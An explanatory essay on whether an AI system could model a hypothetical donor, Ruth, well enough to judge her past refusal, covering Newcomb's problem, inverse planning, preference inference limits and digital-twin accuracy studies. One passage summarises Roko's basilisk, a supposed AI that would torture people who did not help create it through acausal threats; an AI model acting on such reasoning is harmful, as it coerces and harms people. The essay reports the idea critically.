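# Can an agent model a person accurately enough to judge their past choices?

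## What does it mean to model a person well enough to judge them?

A model of a person turns evidence about them into answers about what they think, want or would do. Biographers model their subjects informally, as do jurors deciding whether a defendant meant any harm. Banks and advertisers build numerical models from payment histories. More recently, researchers have given language models long interviews with real people and asked the models to reply as the interviewees would. Philosophers have discussed far more powerful models since the 1960s, mostly to test theories of rational choice. Whether any such model could justify a verdict on someone's past conduct depends on what the verdict concerns, how the model works and how often it is right. A *predictor* is any agent or system that forecasts or reconstructs a person's choices, by whatever method. *Records* are everything about a person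 that survives outside their brain: writing, recordings, transactions, survey answers and other people's memories.

Suppose that in March 2026 a campaign writes to a woman called Ruth to ask for $500 towards a research fund. She reads the letter and replies two days later that she won't give. A century later, a computer system sets out to judge her. It has her messages, a list of her purchases, and the transcript of a long interview she gave in 2026. Nobody ever scanned her brain, and everyone who knew her is dead.

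### The act, the motive and the choice she never faced

The act is that Ruth declined. The system can establish this by reading the archive, since her reply is among the messages and no payment to the fund appears among the purchases. It could still be wrong, because she might have changed her mind and given cash, or a later message might be missing. A better theory of Ruth's psychology would not fix these gaps in the archive.

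Her motive is harder to establish, because very different states of mind can lead to the same refusal. Ruth may have been short of money that month, thought the fund wasteful, supported a rival one, resented the tone of the letter, or not cared about the people the research would help. The interview might contain her own explanation, which would be evidence, but people misremember their reasons and tidy them up for an interviewer. To infer her motive from the refusal, the system needs a model of Ruth, meaning some account of how her beliefs and wants produced her actions.

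The system might also try to predict whether she would have given if a friend had asked, if she had earned twice as much, or if she had known what people in 2126 know about the fund's results. Even a complete archive would not contain the answer, because these events never took place. Answering requires a model that accepts altered circumstances as input.

A person's motive for a choice and what they would have done in other circumstances are evidence about each other. If lack of money was Ruth's whole reason for not giving, she would have given in a richer year, and a habit of giving freely whenever she was better off would support that reading. But removing a real motive does not always change the choice. Suppose Ruth was short of money and also distrusted the fund, and either would have been enough to stop her. She would still have declined if she had been richer, so a system that tested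 only the richer case would wrongly conclude that money had nothing to do with it.

### Three ways to model her

A *statistical model of a person* maps facts about that person to likely choices without reproducing the thinking behind them. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a simple version that sorts people into categories, counts how often the members of each category have made each choice, and predicts the more common one. The categories need not be obviously related to the choice. In one of Neal's examples, a predictor works in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians and is right 80 percent of the time. The townspeople cannot tell whether it relies on church membership lists, library loans, restaurant orders or bowling scores.

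For Ruth, the inputs would be her purchases and messages, plus the same data on many other people whose responses to such letters are known. The output would be the probability that a person with her profile declines. The method can also answer some hypothetical questions, if the data include people like her who faced the altered circumstances and who did not differ from her in another way that affects giving. It reveals almost nothing about motive, because bowling scores can predict a choice without being anyone's reason for it.

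A predictor can also be highly accurate across a group while knowing little about one member. Neal imagines a philosophy graduate student who used to be a military intelligence officer. A predictor could be right about 99 percent of philosophy graduate students but have no skill at predicting the rare one with that background, so she has reason to doubt that the 99 percent applies to her. Adding more attributes helps up to a point. Once the description of a person includes fine details of brain anatomy, no earlier person in the data closely matches it, and Neal argues that only strong knowledge of how brains work would then let a predictor use those details.

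A *simulation of a person* reproduces the steps of the person's deliberation as well as its result. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". The predictor makes a replica of someone, puts it in a replica of their predicament, and sees what it does. Lewis thought an atom-for-atom duplicate would be one good sort of replica, but that a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper might also serve if the arrangement corresponded to the person in the right way. He also thought that even a poor replica may have some predictive power, and that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same position. A juror who asks what she would have done with Ruth's letter in her hand is running a rough simulation.

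A good simulation needs much more than a profile. It would have to include what Ruth believed about the fund, what she wanted, how she weighed one thing against another, what came to mind while she was deciding, and her surroundings. Neal points out that a decision can depend on whether an old memory happens to surface, or on whether a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. The benefit is that her reasons appear among the simulation's steps, and the operators can change the circumstances and run it again.

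All of this depends on the simulated steps being the ones Ruth actually took. Many lines of thought could have led her to "no", and the system can check its simulation only against the records, which for this decision contain the "no" and perhaps a sentence of explanation. It could match every recorded choice she made and still reach them by reasoning she never went through. The same doubt applies to a *digital twin*, a language model given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. It may write out a plausible train of thought, but without evidence that the person thought that way, it is safer to treat the twin as a statistical model.

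To make a *copy of a person's brain state*, someone records the brain in enough detail to reproduce how it would go on working, then runs the copy. The detail needed depends on the purpose. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that replicating a brain's computations down to the level of individual synapses would suffice for conscious experience. Making the same choices as the original is a stronger requirement. Neal thinks it likely that a sufficiently good simulation could in principle produce a conscious being quite similar to the original, but he expects that for some people this being would have a significant chance of deciding differently, because their decisions depend on small details of memory and timing. Perfect copying is impossible under current physics, since nobody can duplicate a quantum state without disturbing it. Whether a coarser measurement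 would be enough is an open empirical question. Neal contrasts people with programs on ordinary digital computers, which anyone with access could duplicate and run in the same artificial environment to get a perfect forecast.

With a good copy, the operators could replay the decision, vary the circumstances, or ask the copy about it. But it would be a copy of Ruth on the day of the scan. If the scan came a year after the letter, the copy would contain her later memory of why she refused, and questioning it would be much like questioning any other witness. No scan of the actual Ruth exists. The system of 2126 could construct a brain state that fits her records, but many different brain states would fit, and choosing among them takes the same guesswork as building a simulation from the records.

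### Where the question arises in philosophy

Three arguments, each from a different debate, rely on predictors or simulators of this strength.

The oldest of these thought experiments is *Newcomb's problem*, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor in whose skill you have enormous confidence has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. You know all of this when you choose.

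| | Predictor expected you to take one box | Predictor expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box is that people who take only the opaque box almost always find the million, while people who take both almost always leave with $1,000. Others argue for taking both because the million is already in the box or it is not, and either way you get $1,000 more. In his 1974 *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle. Eighty-nine favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and most of the others thought the set-up was impossible or contradictory.

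A prediction can be made after the choice it predicts. Lewis noted that we credit new theories with "predicting" phenomena that people had already observed, and he argued that Newcomb's problem keeps its character even if the predictive process runs after the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on that process. Ruth's case does not currently meet this condition, because her refusal caused the message that the system has on file. To predict her choice in Lewis's sense, the system would have to ignore the message and anything else her refusal caused, and reconstruct the choice from the remaining evidence.

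The disagreement over the boxes is also a disagreement about theories of rational choice. Under *causal decision theory*, a person should choose the act whose causal effects are best, and its defenders take both boxes. Under *evidential decision theory*, a person should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand, and its defenders generally take one. *Logical decision theory* is a family of rules (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory) that treat a choice as determining the output of every process that computes the same decision. If the predictor predicts your choice by running your reasoning on its own machine, that run is one of those processes.

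Bostrom considers a future civilisation with enough computing power to run detailed simulations of its ancestors. He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation at our level survives to that stage, almost none that survive run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. The simulated people need human-like minds, but none of them has to match a particular person such as Ruth, so the argument could succeed even if nobody could ever reconstruct a named individual. Bostrom adds that simulators might reward or punish the people they simulate, perhaps on moral criteria. Such a judge would have little to reconstruct, because the person's life would be running on the judge's own computer.

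A user called Roko posted the remaining argument in 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* summarises it as the claim that a sufficiently powerful AI agent would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but had not worked to create it. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes a passage from the original post that describes the people at risk as "potential donors". Ruth could be one of them if her fund had helped to create the system that now holds her records. Roko used timeless decision theory to connect the future punishment with the present choice. The threat is *acausal*, which means that it is meant to work because its target predicts it, with no causal path from the future system back to her. Other users broadly rejected the argument, objecting that an agent that already exists has no real reason to carry out the threat.

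### How accurate is accurate enough?

The accuracy a model needs depends on its use. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who received the fund's letter declined. A system that answers "declined" for everyone is right 95 percent of the time without using any information about Ruth. That may be accurate enough for someone planning the fund's next appeal, who needs to know how many people declined but not which ones.

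Blame falls on one person, and being right about other people does not make up for being wrong about her. Blame also requires accuracy about her reasons, which a forecast can leave out. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a philosophy paper, contrasts predicting your own future, which rests on evidence of what is likely, with deciding it, which rests on your reasons for acting. In its most radical example, neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain that lets them control her thoughts and behaviour, and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them and predicts that she will go, but she has not weighed any reasons for walking. A system that predicts someone else's choice can also miss the reasons for it. It might use Ruth's postcode and grocery bills to put the chance of her refusal at 99 percent, and be right, without knowing why she refused. The forecast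 would not help if the judgement depends on whether she was callous or merely broke.

Someone might also use a predictor to change what a person does, as Roko's imagined agent would. The effect then depends on how accurate the chooser believes the predictor to be when choosing. Philosophers disagree widely about how much accuracy that takes, even in Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs are explicit. Nozick, as Neal reports, thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60 percent everyone would take both boxes. Lewis held that the two conceptions of rationality already clash when the chooser thinks the predictor little better than chance. In both cases, the relevant accuracy is the chooser's own estimate beforehand. Ruth, writing her reply in 2026, cannot inspect a system that will be built long after her death. Its accuracy makes no difference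 to what she does if she has never heard of it, but if she expects it to judge her, even a hopelessly crude model might be enough to make her give.

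## How can a person's motives be inferred from what they did?

The system of 2126 can read in its archive that Ruth declined, but it has to infer why. People make inferences like this all day. Someone who sees a colleague put on her coat at noon concludes that she wants lunch and that she expects to find it outside the building. Philosophers and psychologists call this ability *mindreading*, and they have disagreed since the 1980s about how it works.

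### Reading other people

According to *theory-theory*, people apply a body of mostly unspoken knowledge about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the typical rule that, other things being equal, someone who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will decide to take that action. An observer who knows what Ruth wants and believes can use this rule to predict what she will do, and one who knows only what she did can work backwards and ask which wants and beliefs would have led her to do it. Some supporters of the theory think children discover these rules much as scientists do, by testing guesses against evidence. Others think much of the knowledge is innate.

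Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed an alternative in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed it most fully in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*. Under their *simulation theory*, people rarely need the rules because they can experiment with their own minds. A chess player imagines having her opponent's position and aims, decides what move she would make, and attributes that move to her opponent. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics or test a model plane, and in simulation the observer's own mind serves as the model.

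"Simulation" has a narrower meaning in this debate than it had in the discussion of Ruth's brain and deliberation. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that mental simulation means reusing the mechanisms that produce one's own thoughts. By her standard, a computer that reproduced the steps of Ruth's deliberation from a large store of psychological data would be applying a theory rather than simulating her.

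Using one's own mind to model another person's works well when the two minds are alike, and less well the more they differ. By default, the observer makes no adjustment for the differences. Suppose an acquaintance is about to vote, and candidate A seems the obvious choice to the observer. To predict a vote for B, she has to set aside her own preference and imagine having his, perhaps by recalling things he has said. Because this takes effort, simulation theorists predict that people will often attribute their own mental states to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such errors are widespread and gives as the standard example the *curse of knowledge*, the tendency to assume that others know what we know. A judge in 2126 who knows how the fund's research turned out could easily interpret Ruth's refusal as if Ruth had known too.

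Huntington's disease can damage the brain mechanism involved in feeling disgust. Research suggests that patients who have difficulty feeling disgust also have difficulty recognising it in other people's faces, even though their sight and their knowledge about disgust are intact. They can still attribute disgust correctly from other visual cues. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concluded that people use both simulation and theory to recognise disgust, and most researchers now expect a mixture of the two to explain mindreading in general.

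A judge very unlike a human would have to rely mostly on theory. In 1987, Daniel Dennett argued that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. He thought the same was true of pretending to be another person. Heal and Goldman replied that people are similar enough for one to stand in for another, but they accepted his point about bridges. So a machine that asked itself what it would have done with Ruth's letter might learn only about itself. It could still judge well if it had a good theory of human psychology, and it might avoid some of the errors people make by projecting themselves onto others.

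### From act to motive by Bayes' rule

Working backwards from an act to its reasons can be made into a calculation. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed a framework for doing this. Planning goes from a person's goals and beliefs to an action. *Inverse planning* goes from the action back to the goals and beliefs, by asking which of them would have made the action likely. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

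P(motive | act) ∝ P(act | motive) × P(motive)

P(motive) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to a motive before seeing the act. P(act | motive) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that motive would act this way. The observer multiplies the two for each motive on the list, then scales the results so they add up to 100 percent. The scaled result, P(motive | act), is the *posterior*.

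*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. Participants watched animations of a student leaving his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides a second parking spot, which may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

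Their computer model starts with many combinations of tastes and initial beliefs. For each combination, it calculates how likely the student would be to take the observed path if he planned efficiently, disliked walking further than necessary and occasionally made a mistake. In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw 19 paths taken by a man whose tastes they knew, and had to work out from his movements where three food carts stood. The researchers also tested three simpler models. In one, the walker always knew where everything was. In another, he didn't mind how far he walked. The third used only cues from his movements and surroundings, without modelling his mind. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and the participants' average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

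| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart locations (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model matched people's judgements well on all three tasks. Movement cues matched them about as well on beliefs, but much worse on the other two tasks. The models that left out false beliefs or effort could not reproduce the belief judgements at all, so an observer who is wrong about one part of a person's psychology may also be wrong about others.

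These figures measure agreement with human judges. The student was a shape on a screen with no real desires, so the experiments could not show how often people are right about someone's motives. Baker and colleagues also left five further scenarios out of their analysis because the paths did not make sense for a rational agent. They suggest that people may plan efficiently when they walk towards food, and that observers may wrongly expect the same rationality in other settings. Deciding whether to give money to a stranger's research fund could well be one of those settings.

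Ruth's judge would also have only the traces her behaviour left. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger point out in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* that people reason from such traces too. A chewed pencil suggests that its owner was anxious, and an open door suggests that someone left in a hurry. An observer who has only traces must infer what happened as well as why.

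### One refusal, then three acts

Suppose the system considers three motives for Ruth's refusal: she was stingy, she was too hurried that week to think about the letter, or she distrusted the charity. It has no reason to favour any of them, so it starts by giving each a probability of one third. It estimates that a stingy person would refuse 95 percent of the time, a hurried person 90 percent and a distrustful person 80 percent.

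Because the priors are equal, the system can divide each likelihood by their total, 2.65. The posteriors are about 36 percent for stinginess, 34 percent for hurry and 30 percent for distrust, compared with 33 percent each before the refusal. The refusal is almost no evidence of her motive, because nearly everyone refuses, whatever their motive.

The system learns more from acts in situations where the three motives would lead to different behaviour. Suppose the archive shows that the fund sent a reminder a month later, in a quiet week, and Ruth declined again. A stingy or distrustful person would probably do that, but someone who had merely been busy would often reconsider. The posteriors become roughly 50 percent for stinginess, 15 for hurry and 35 for distrust. Then the system finds that she gave $500 to another charity in the same week, which a stingy person would rarely do.

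| What Ruth did | Likelihood if stingy | If hurried | If distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined the first letter | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Declined the reminder in a quiet week | 95% | 30% | 80% |
| Gave $500 to another charity | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| **Posterior after all three acts** | **11%** | **26%** | **63%** |

Stinginess was the leading explanation after two refusals, but one donation made it the least likely of the three. More refusals would have been less useful. If Ruth had refused ten letters in circumstances just like the first, the posterior probabilities would be about 57 percent for stinginess and 33 and 10 percent for the other two motives. That shift comes entirely from the small differences between the refusal rates of 95, 90 and 80 percent, which the system had only estimated. If all three kinds of people really refuse 90 percent of the time, the motives would stay equally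 likely after any number of refusals.

The priors matter too, though less as evidence accumulates. A system that began with stinginess at 60 percent and the other two motives at 20 percent each would finish with distrust at 51 percent and stinginess at 27. The calculation can't identify a motive that isn't on the list. If Ruth refused because the letter's tone annoyed her, the system will divide the probability among three wrong motives. Distrust would probably rank highest, since an annoyed person might also refuse the reminder and give elsewhere.

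### Different goals, same behaviour

The likelihoods in the table depend on an assumption about how people act on what they want. The system gave a stingy person a 95 percent chance of refusing because people who want to keep their money usually act in ways that keep it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn about someone's goals without such an assumption.

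They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* is what she wants and how much she wants it. The *planner* is everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her *policy*, which is what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann then give the observer an enormous advantage by assuming that it already knows the whole policy. It can predict Ruth perfectly, and it still has to work out what she wants. At least three accounts fit everything she would ever do:

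- Ruth is rational. She wants exactly the things her choices bring about, and she always picks the act that serves her wants best.
- Ruth is anti-rational. She wants the opposite of all those things, and she always picks the act that serves her wants worst.
- Ruth is indifferent. She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour regardless of what anyone puts in the place of her wants.

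A more realistic account, with ordinary human wants and failings, will also fit. So will the same account with every want reversed and a planner that reverses them back. For any set of wants, some planner would turn it into Ruth's actual behaviour. More observation can't help, because the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

The anti-rational Ruth may seem absurd, but *Occam's razor*, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, does not exclude her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that reproduces Ruth's policy has to contain the information in that policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. The three accounts on the list are therefore among the simplest available, since each adds only a brief instruction to the policy, such as "want whatever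 this policy does, and pick what you want most".

A realistic account needs much more detail. In one experiment on *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number sways a judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a real person would have to specify how strong such effects are for her with each product. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the realistic account is probably longer than the empty ones, so Occam's razor would favour the empty ones. Reversing the realistic account adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity barely helps to tell what Ruth wants from the exact opposite.

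The argument has some weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right account is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to languages they consider reasonable. They also give examples to support their claim that realistic accounts are longer, but present it as a conjecture. Their proof that behaviour alone is compatible with any set of wants doesn't depend on assumptions about simplicity.

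Observers are unlikely to conclude that Ruth was anti-rational, but they may be misled when two accounts of her motives are both believable. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds very strong cards, but Bob has been betting as if his were even stronger. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have decided, from the cards, that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have decided from his confidence that he has the better hand. Calling is the right move in both cases, even though the two goals are opposites in this hand. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might tell them apart, since she evaluates the cards in the first case and Bob in the second.

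Ruth's refusal can similarly be explained in two ways. She may have cared nothing about the research and judged the fund correctly, or she may have cared a great deal about the research and believed, on poor grounds, that the fund would waste the money.

### What extra assumptions can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless, because people routinely judge what others want and where they went wrong, and often agree. Since behaviour alone cannot produce that agreement, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest giving an artificial observer some version of them. They also note that Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A system built in 2126 might similarly interpret behaviour from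 2026 using assumptions that no one shared at the time.

The simplest widely used assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. This assumption works badly when the mistakes follow a pattern. If Ruth puts off every unpleasant letter until it is too late, an observer who treats each delay as a random error will eventually conclude that she wants to miss deadlines. To handle some of these patterns, Owain Evans and colleagues built specific biases into the model, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated the bias and the preferences together.

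Economists have obtained useful results by making stronger assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences by assuming that people maximise their expected rewards, given their beliefs. One study it describes used Danish car buyers' behaviour under a very high car tax to estimate their preferences, then calculated what they would do under lower taxes that Denmark had hardly ever tried. Another inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Like the question of whether a richer Ruth would have given, these questions are hypothetical, but their answers concern populations. Many different reward functions can still explain the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust count among the foundational problems of both fields.

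Recent work has begun to measure how much each assumption lets an observer infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. If the observer assumes only that she will eventually do about as well as possible, it can identify her favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing else about her preferences. It could discover that Ruth preferred refusing to giving, but not whether she was nearly undecided. Assuming a particular version of noisy rationality allows much more precise estimates, but it treats the person as choosing noisily among options whose values she has worked out perfectly, and real people don't work out those values perfectly.

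*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested estimating preferences and decision errors together, using language models given personas with set priorities. The joint model generally predicted their unseen choices better than a benchmark that acted perfectly on those priorities. It also did better than a model that kept the priorities fixed and allowed for imprecise choice. This is a good reason to model imperfect decision-making when the aim is prediction, but it is weaker evidence about motives, because Armstrong and Mindermann's competing accounts of Ruth all predict her equally well.

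### Watching and intervening

Following someone through many different environments lets an observer work out her goals if she always chooses perfectly, but not if she is irrational in ways the observer doesn't know. The system could learn so much about Ruth from the donation to another charity only because the likelihoods already fixed how each motive would affect her behaviour.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about bias. A user repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates, and an observer sees only which machine he picks. Suppose one machine pays out half the time, but the user mistakes one loss in five for a win, so he thinks it pays out 60 percent of the time. An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs would behave in exactly the same way if the machine really paid out 60 percent of the time. The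 observer can therefore only guess which user it is watching, however long it watches.

They also examine *confirmation bias*, where the user ignores losses on a machine he already believes in. He may get stuck on an inferior machine forever, so years of consistent choices don't necessarily mean that someone has found what suits him best. An observer can sometimes expose this bias by forcing a long run of losses on the machine. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start keeps playing. The test can fail when the bias is a fixed misreading of results, as in the 60 percent example.

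Nobody can run a test like that on Ruth after her death. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of how this limits what can be inferred from an archive. If two possible worlds would produce the same records with the same probabilities, but the person's preferred action differs between them, any method that uses only the records must be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds. Adding more records of the same kind won't change that, so even a huge archive doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The proof doesn't show that Ruth's archive has this defect. Her records may well be enough to distinguish the explanations that matter, especially if someone can justify ruling out the stranger ones.

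Ruth's behaviour also leaves uncertain what she believed, and therefore what she would have done in other circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much an artificial agent's behaviour reveals about its picture of the world as well as its goals. Several pictures may fit the same behaviour but lead to different acts when circumstances change. We may therefore be able to give only a range of choices Ruth might have made if a friend had asked her to give.

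### Asking her

Ruth gave a long interview, which could help tell the two worlds apart if her statements about her preferences are reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann collect several reasons to doubt such statements. People assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants sometimes reversed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. People also have blind spots about their own biases. For example, a shopper whose social security number had raised her bid for a box of chocolates would probably attribute the bid to the chocolates. Most of this evidence concerns values and biases in general, so it bears only indirectly on how often people misreport the motive for a particular act.

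It is also unclear how Ruth would know why she refused. Gordon suggested that people find out what they believe by looking at the world. Ruth can tell whether she believes that the fund wastes money by asking herself whether it does. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected that this can hardly explain how people know their goals, decisions or intentions, and a motive is closer to those than to a belief. Ruth can't discover why she refused by studying the fund. If she has to interpret her own behaviour to some extent, as an outsider would, she has far better evidence than the system, but she can still get it wrong. She also has a reason to prefer some answers over others.

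The system can treat Ruth's answer as one more act and estimate how likely she would be to give it under each motive. Suppose she told the interviewer that she hadn't trusted the charity. A distrustful person might say so 70 percent of the time, a stingy person 40 percent, because it sounds better than the truth, and a hurried person 20 percent. Combined with the first refusal alone, her answer raises the probability of distrust from 30 to 50 percent and barely changes that of stinginess, which ends at 34 percent. Combined with all three acts, it raises the probability of distrust from 63 to 82 percent. That last figure is valid only if her answer adds evidence beyond the acts. If Ruth no longer remembered her reason, and worked out during the interview that she must have distrusted the fund because she had given to another charity, then the system has counted the donation twice.

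## How accurately do current models predict particular people?

The system of 2126 could also skip the list of motives, give a language model the whole transcript of Ruth's interview, and ask it to answer questions about the letter as Ruth would. Nobody could check the answers with Ruth, but researchers have built digital twins of about three thousand living people and compared the twins' answers with the people's own.

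### A thousand interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. An automated interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked for their life story, then about subjects such as race and policing. Participants said about 6,500 words on average. They then answered a long survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

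The main test used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about subjects such as religion, race relations and government spending since the 1970s. In a revised version of the study from November 2026, the researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each participant and counted how often it chose the exact answer the participant had chosen. When they gave the model a participant's survey answers, they removed the questions it was predicting.

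| Basis for the prediction | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same records, with a model trained further on participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions were more accurate than guessing the most common answer by about one percentage point when they used a person's age, gender, race and politics, and by ten points when they used the interview.

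The last row is *test-retest agreement*, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later. People change their minds, misread questions and sometimes pick an option almost at random. No model can predict all of that, so it makes sense to compare a twin's accuracy with the person's own consistency instead of with 100 percent.

In the 2024 version of the study, the twins ran on the older model GPT-4o. They matched 68.85 percent of participants' answers, while participants matched 81.25 percent of their own when asked again. The often-quoted figure of 85 percent is the first rate divided by the second, though it is easy to mistake for the share of answers the twins got right.

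This kind of ratio is hard to interpret without knowing what a model could score by ignoring the person. A model that always gave the most common answer would score 75 percent on the 2026 figures. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between this baseline and test-retest agreement each method closes. Demographics close about 5 percent of the gap, the interview closes half, and the interview and survey together close two thirds. The model with further training closes nearly 80 percent, the strongest result for twins in any of these studies.

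The revised version is also a stricter test than the original. Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated questions in the interview, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. Even so, participants state the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews, and what they say gives the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted 80 percent of each transcript, the model still got 67.1 percent of the answers right.

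A model can exceed a person's test-retest agreement, the rate at which they give the same answer when asked again. Suppose Ruth would say yes to a question nine times out of ten, depending on her mood. If someone asked her twice, her answers would match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicted yes would be right 90 percent of the time. Test-retest agreement depends on how long researchers wait before asking again. On 108 of the 131 questions that Park and colleagues could compare, participants were more consistent over two weeks than people in earlier surveys had been over two years.

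The twins also predicted personality well. Twins with the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.47 across five traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. Predicting the sample's average score for everyone would produce an error of 0.65, and participants' own scores shifted by 0.30 between the two sessions.

The twins did much worse on choices about money. In the *dictator game*, a participant received $5 and decided how much to give to another participant, who had no say. The other games tested trust and cooperation. The researchers converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on average between the two sessions. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The twins' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, whether they had a few demographic facts or the interview and survey combined. Further training reduced the error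 to 0.24, but the resulting model predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

Two hours of conversation did not help the model predict who would share in the dictator game, the part of this study most similar to Ruth's letter. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The twins also picked the choices that earned the most money too often. Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and two others have a stake in Simile or a similar business. The team collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed.

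### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins a harder test. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance and invited the same people back for 19 further studies, in which 1,784 took part. The studies covered topics including hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods, and many of the questions were new. The researchers gave each twin its person's earlier answers and then ran it through the same studies.

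To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the gap between the person's answer and the twin's by the scale's range, then subtracted the result from 1. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the accuracy was 0.833. They also calculated a correlation for each question, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that gave higher answers than other twins. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

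| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows is small enough to be chance. The extra answers did improve the correlation, but Peng and colleagues point out that 0.197 is about as strong as the relation between height and intelligence. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1, and none did better. Their best correlation with any set-up was 0.232.

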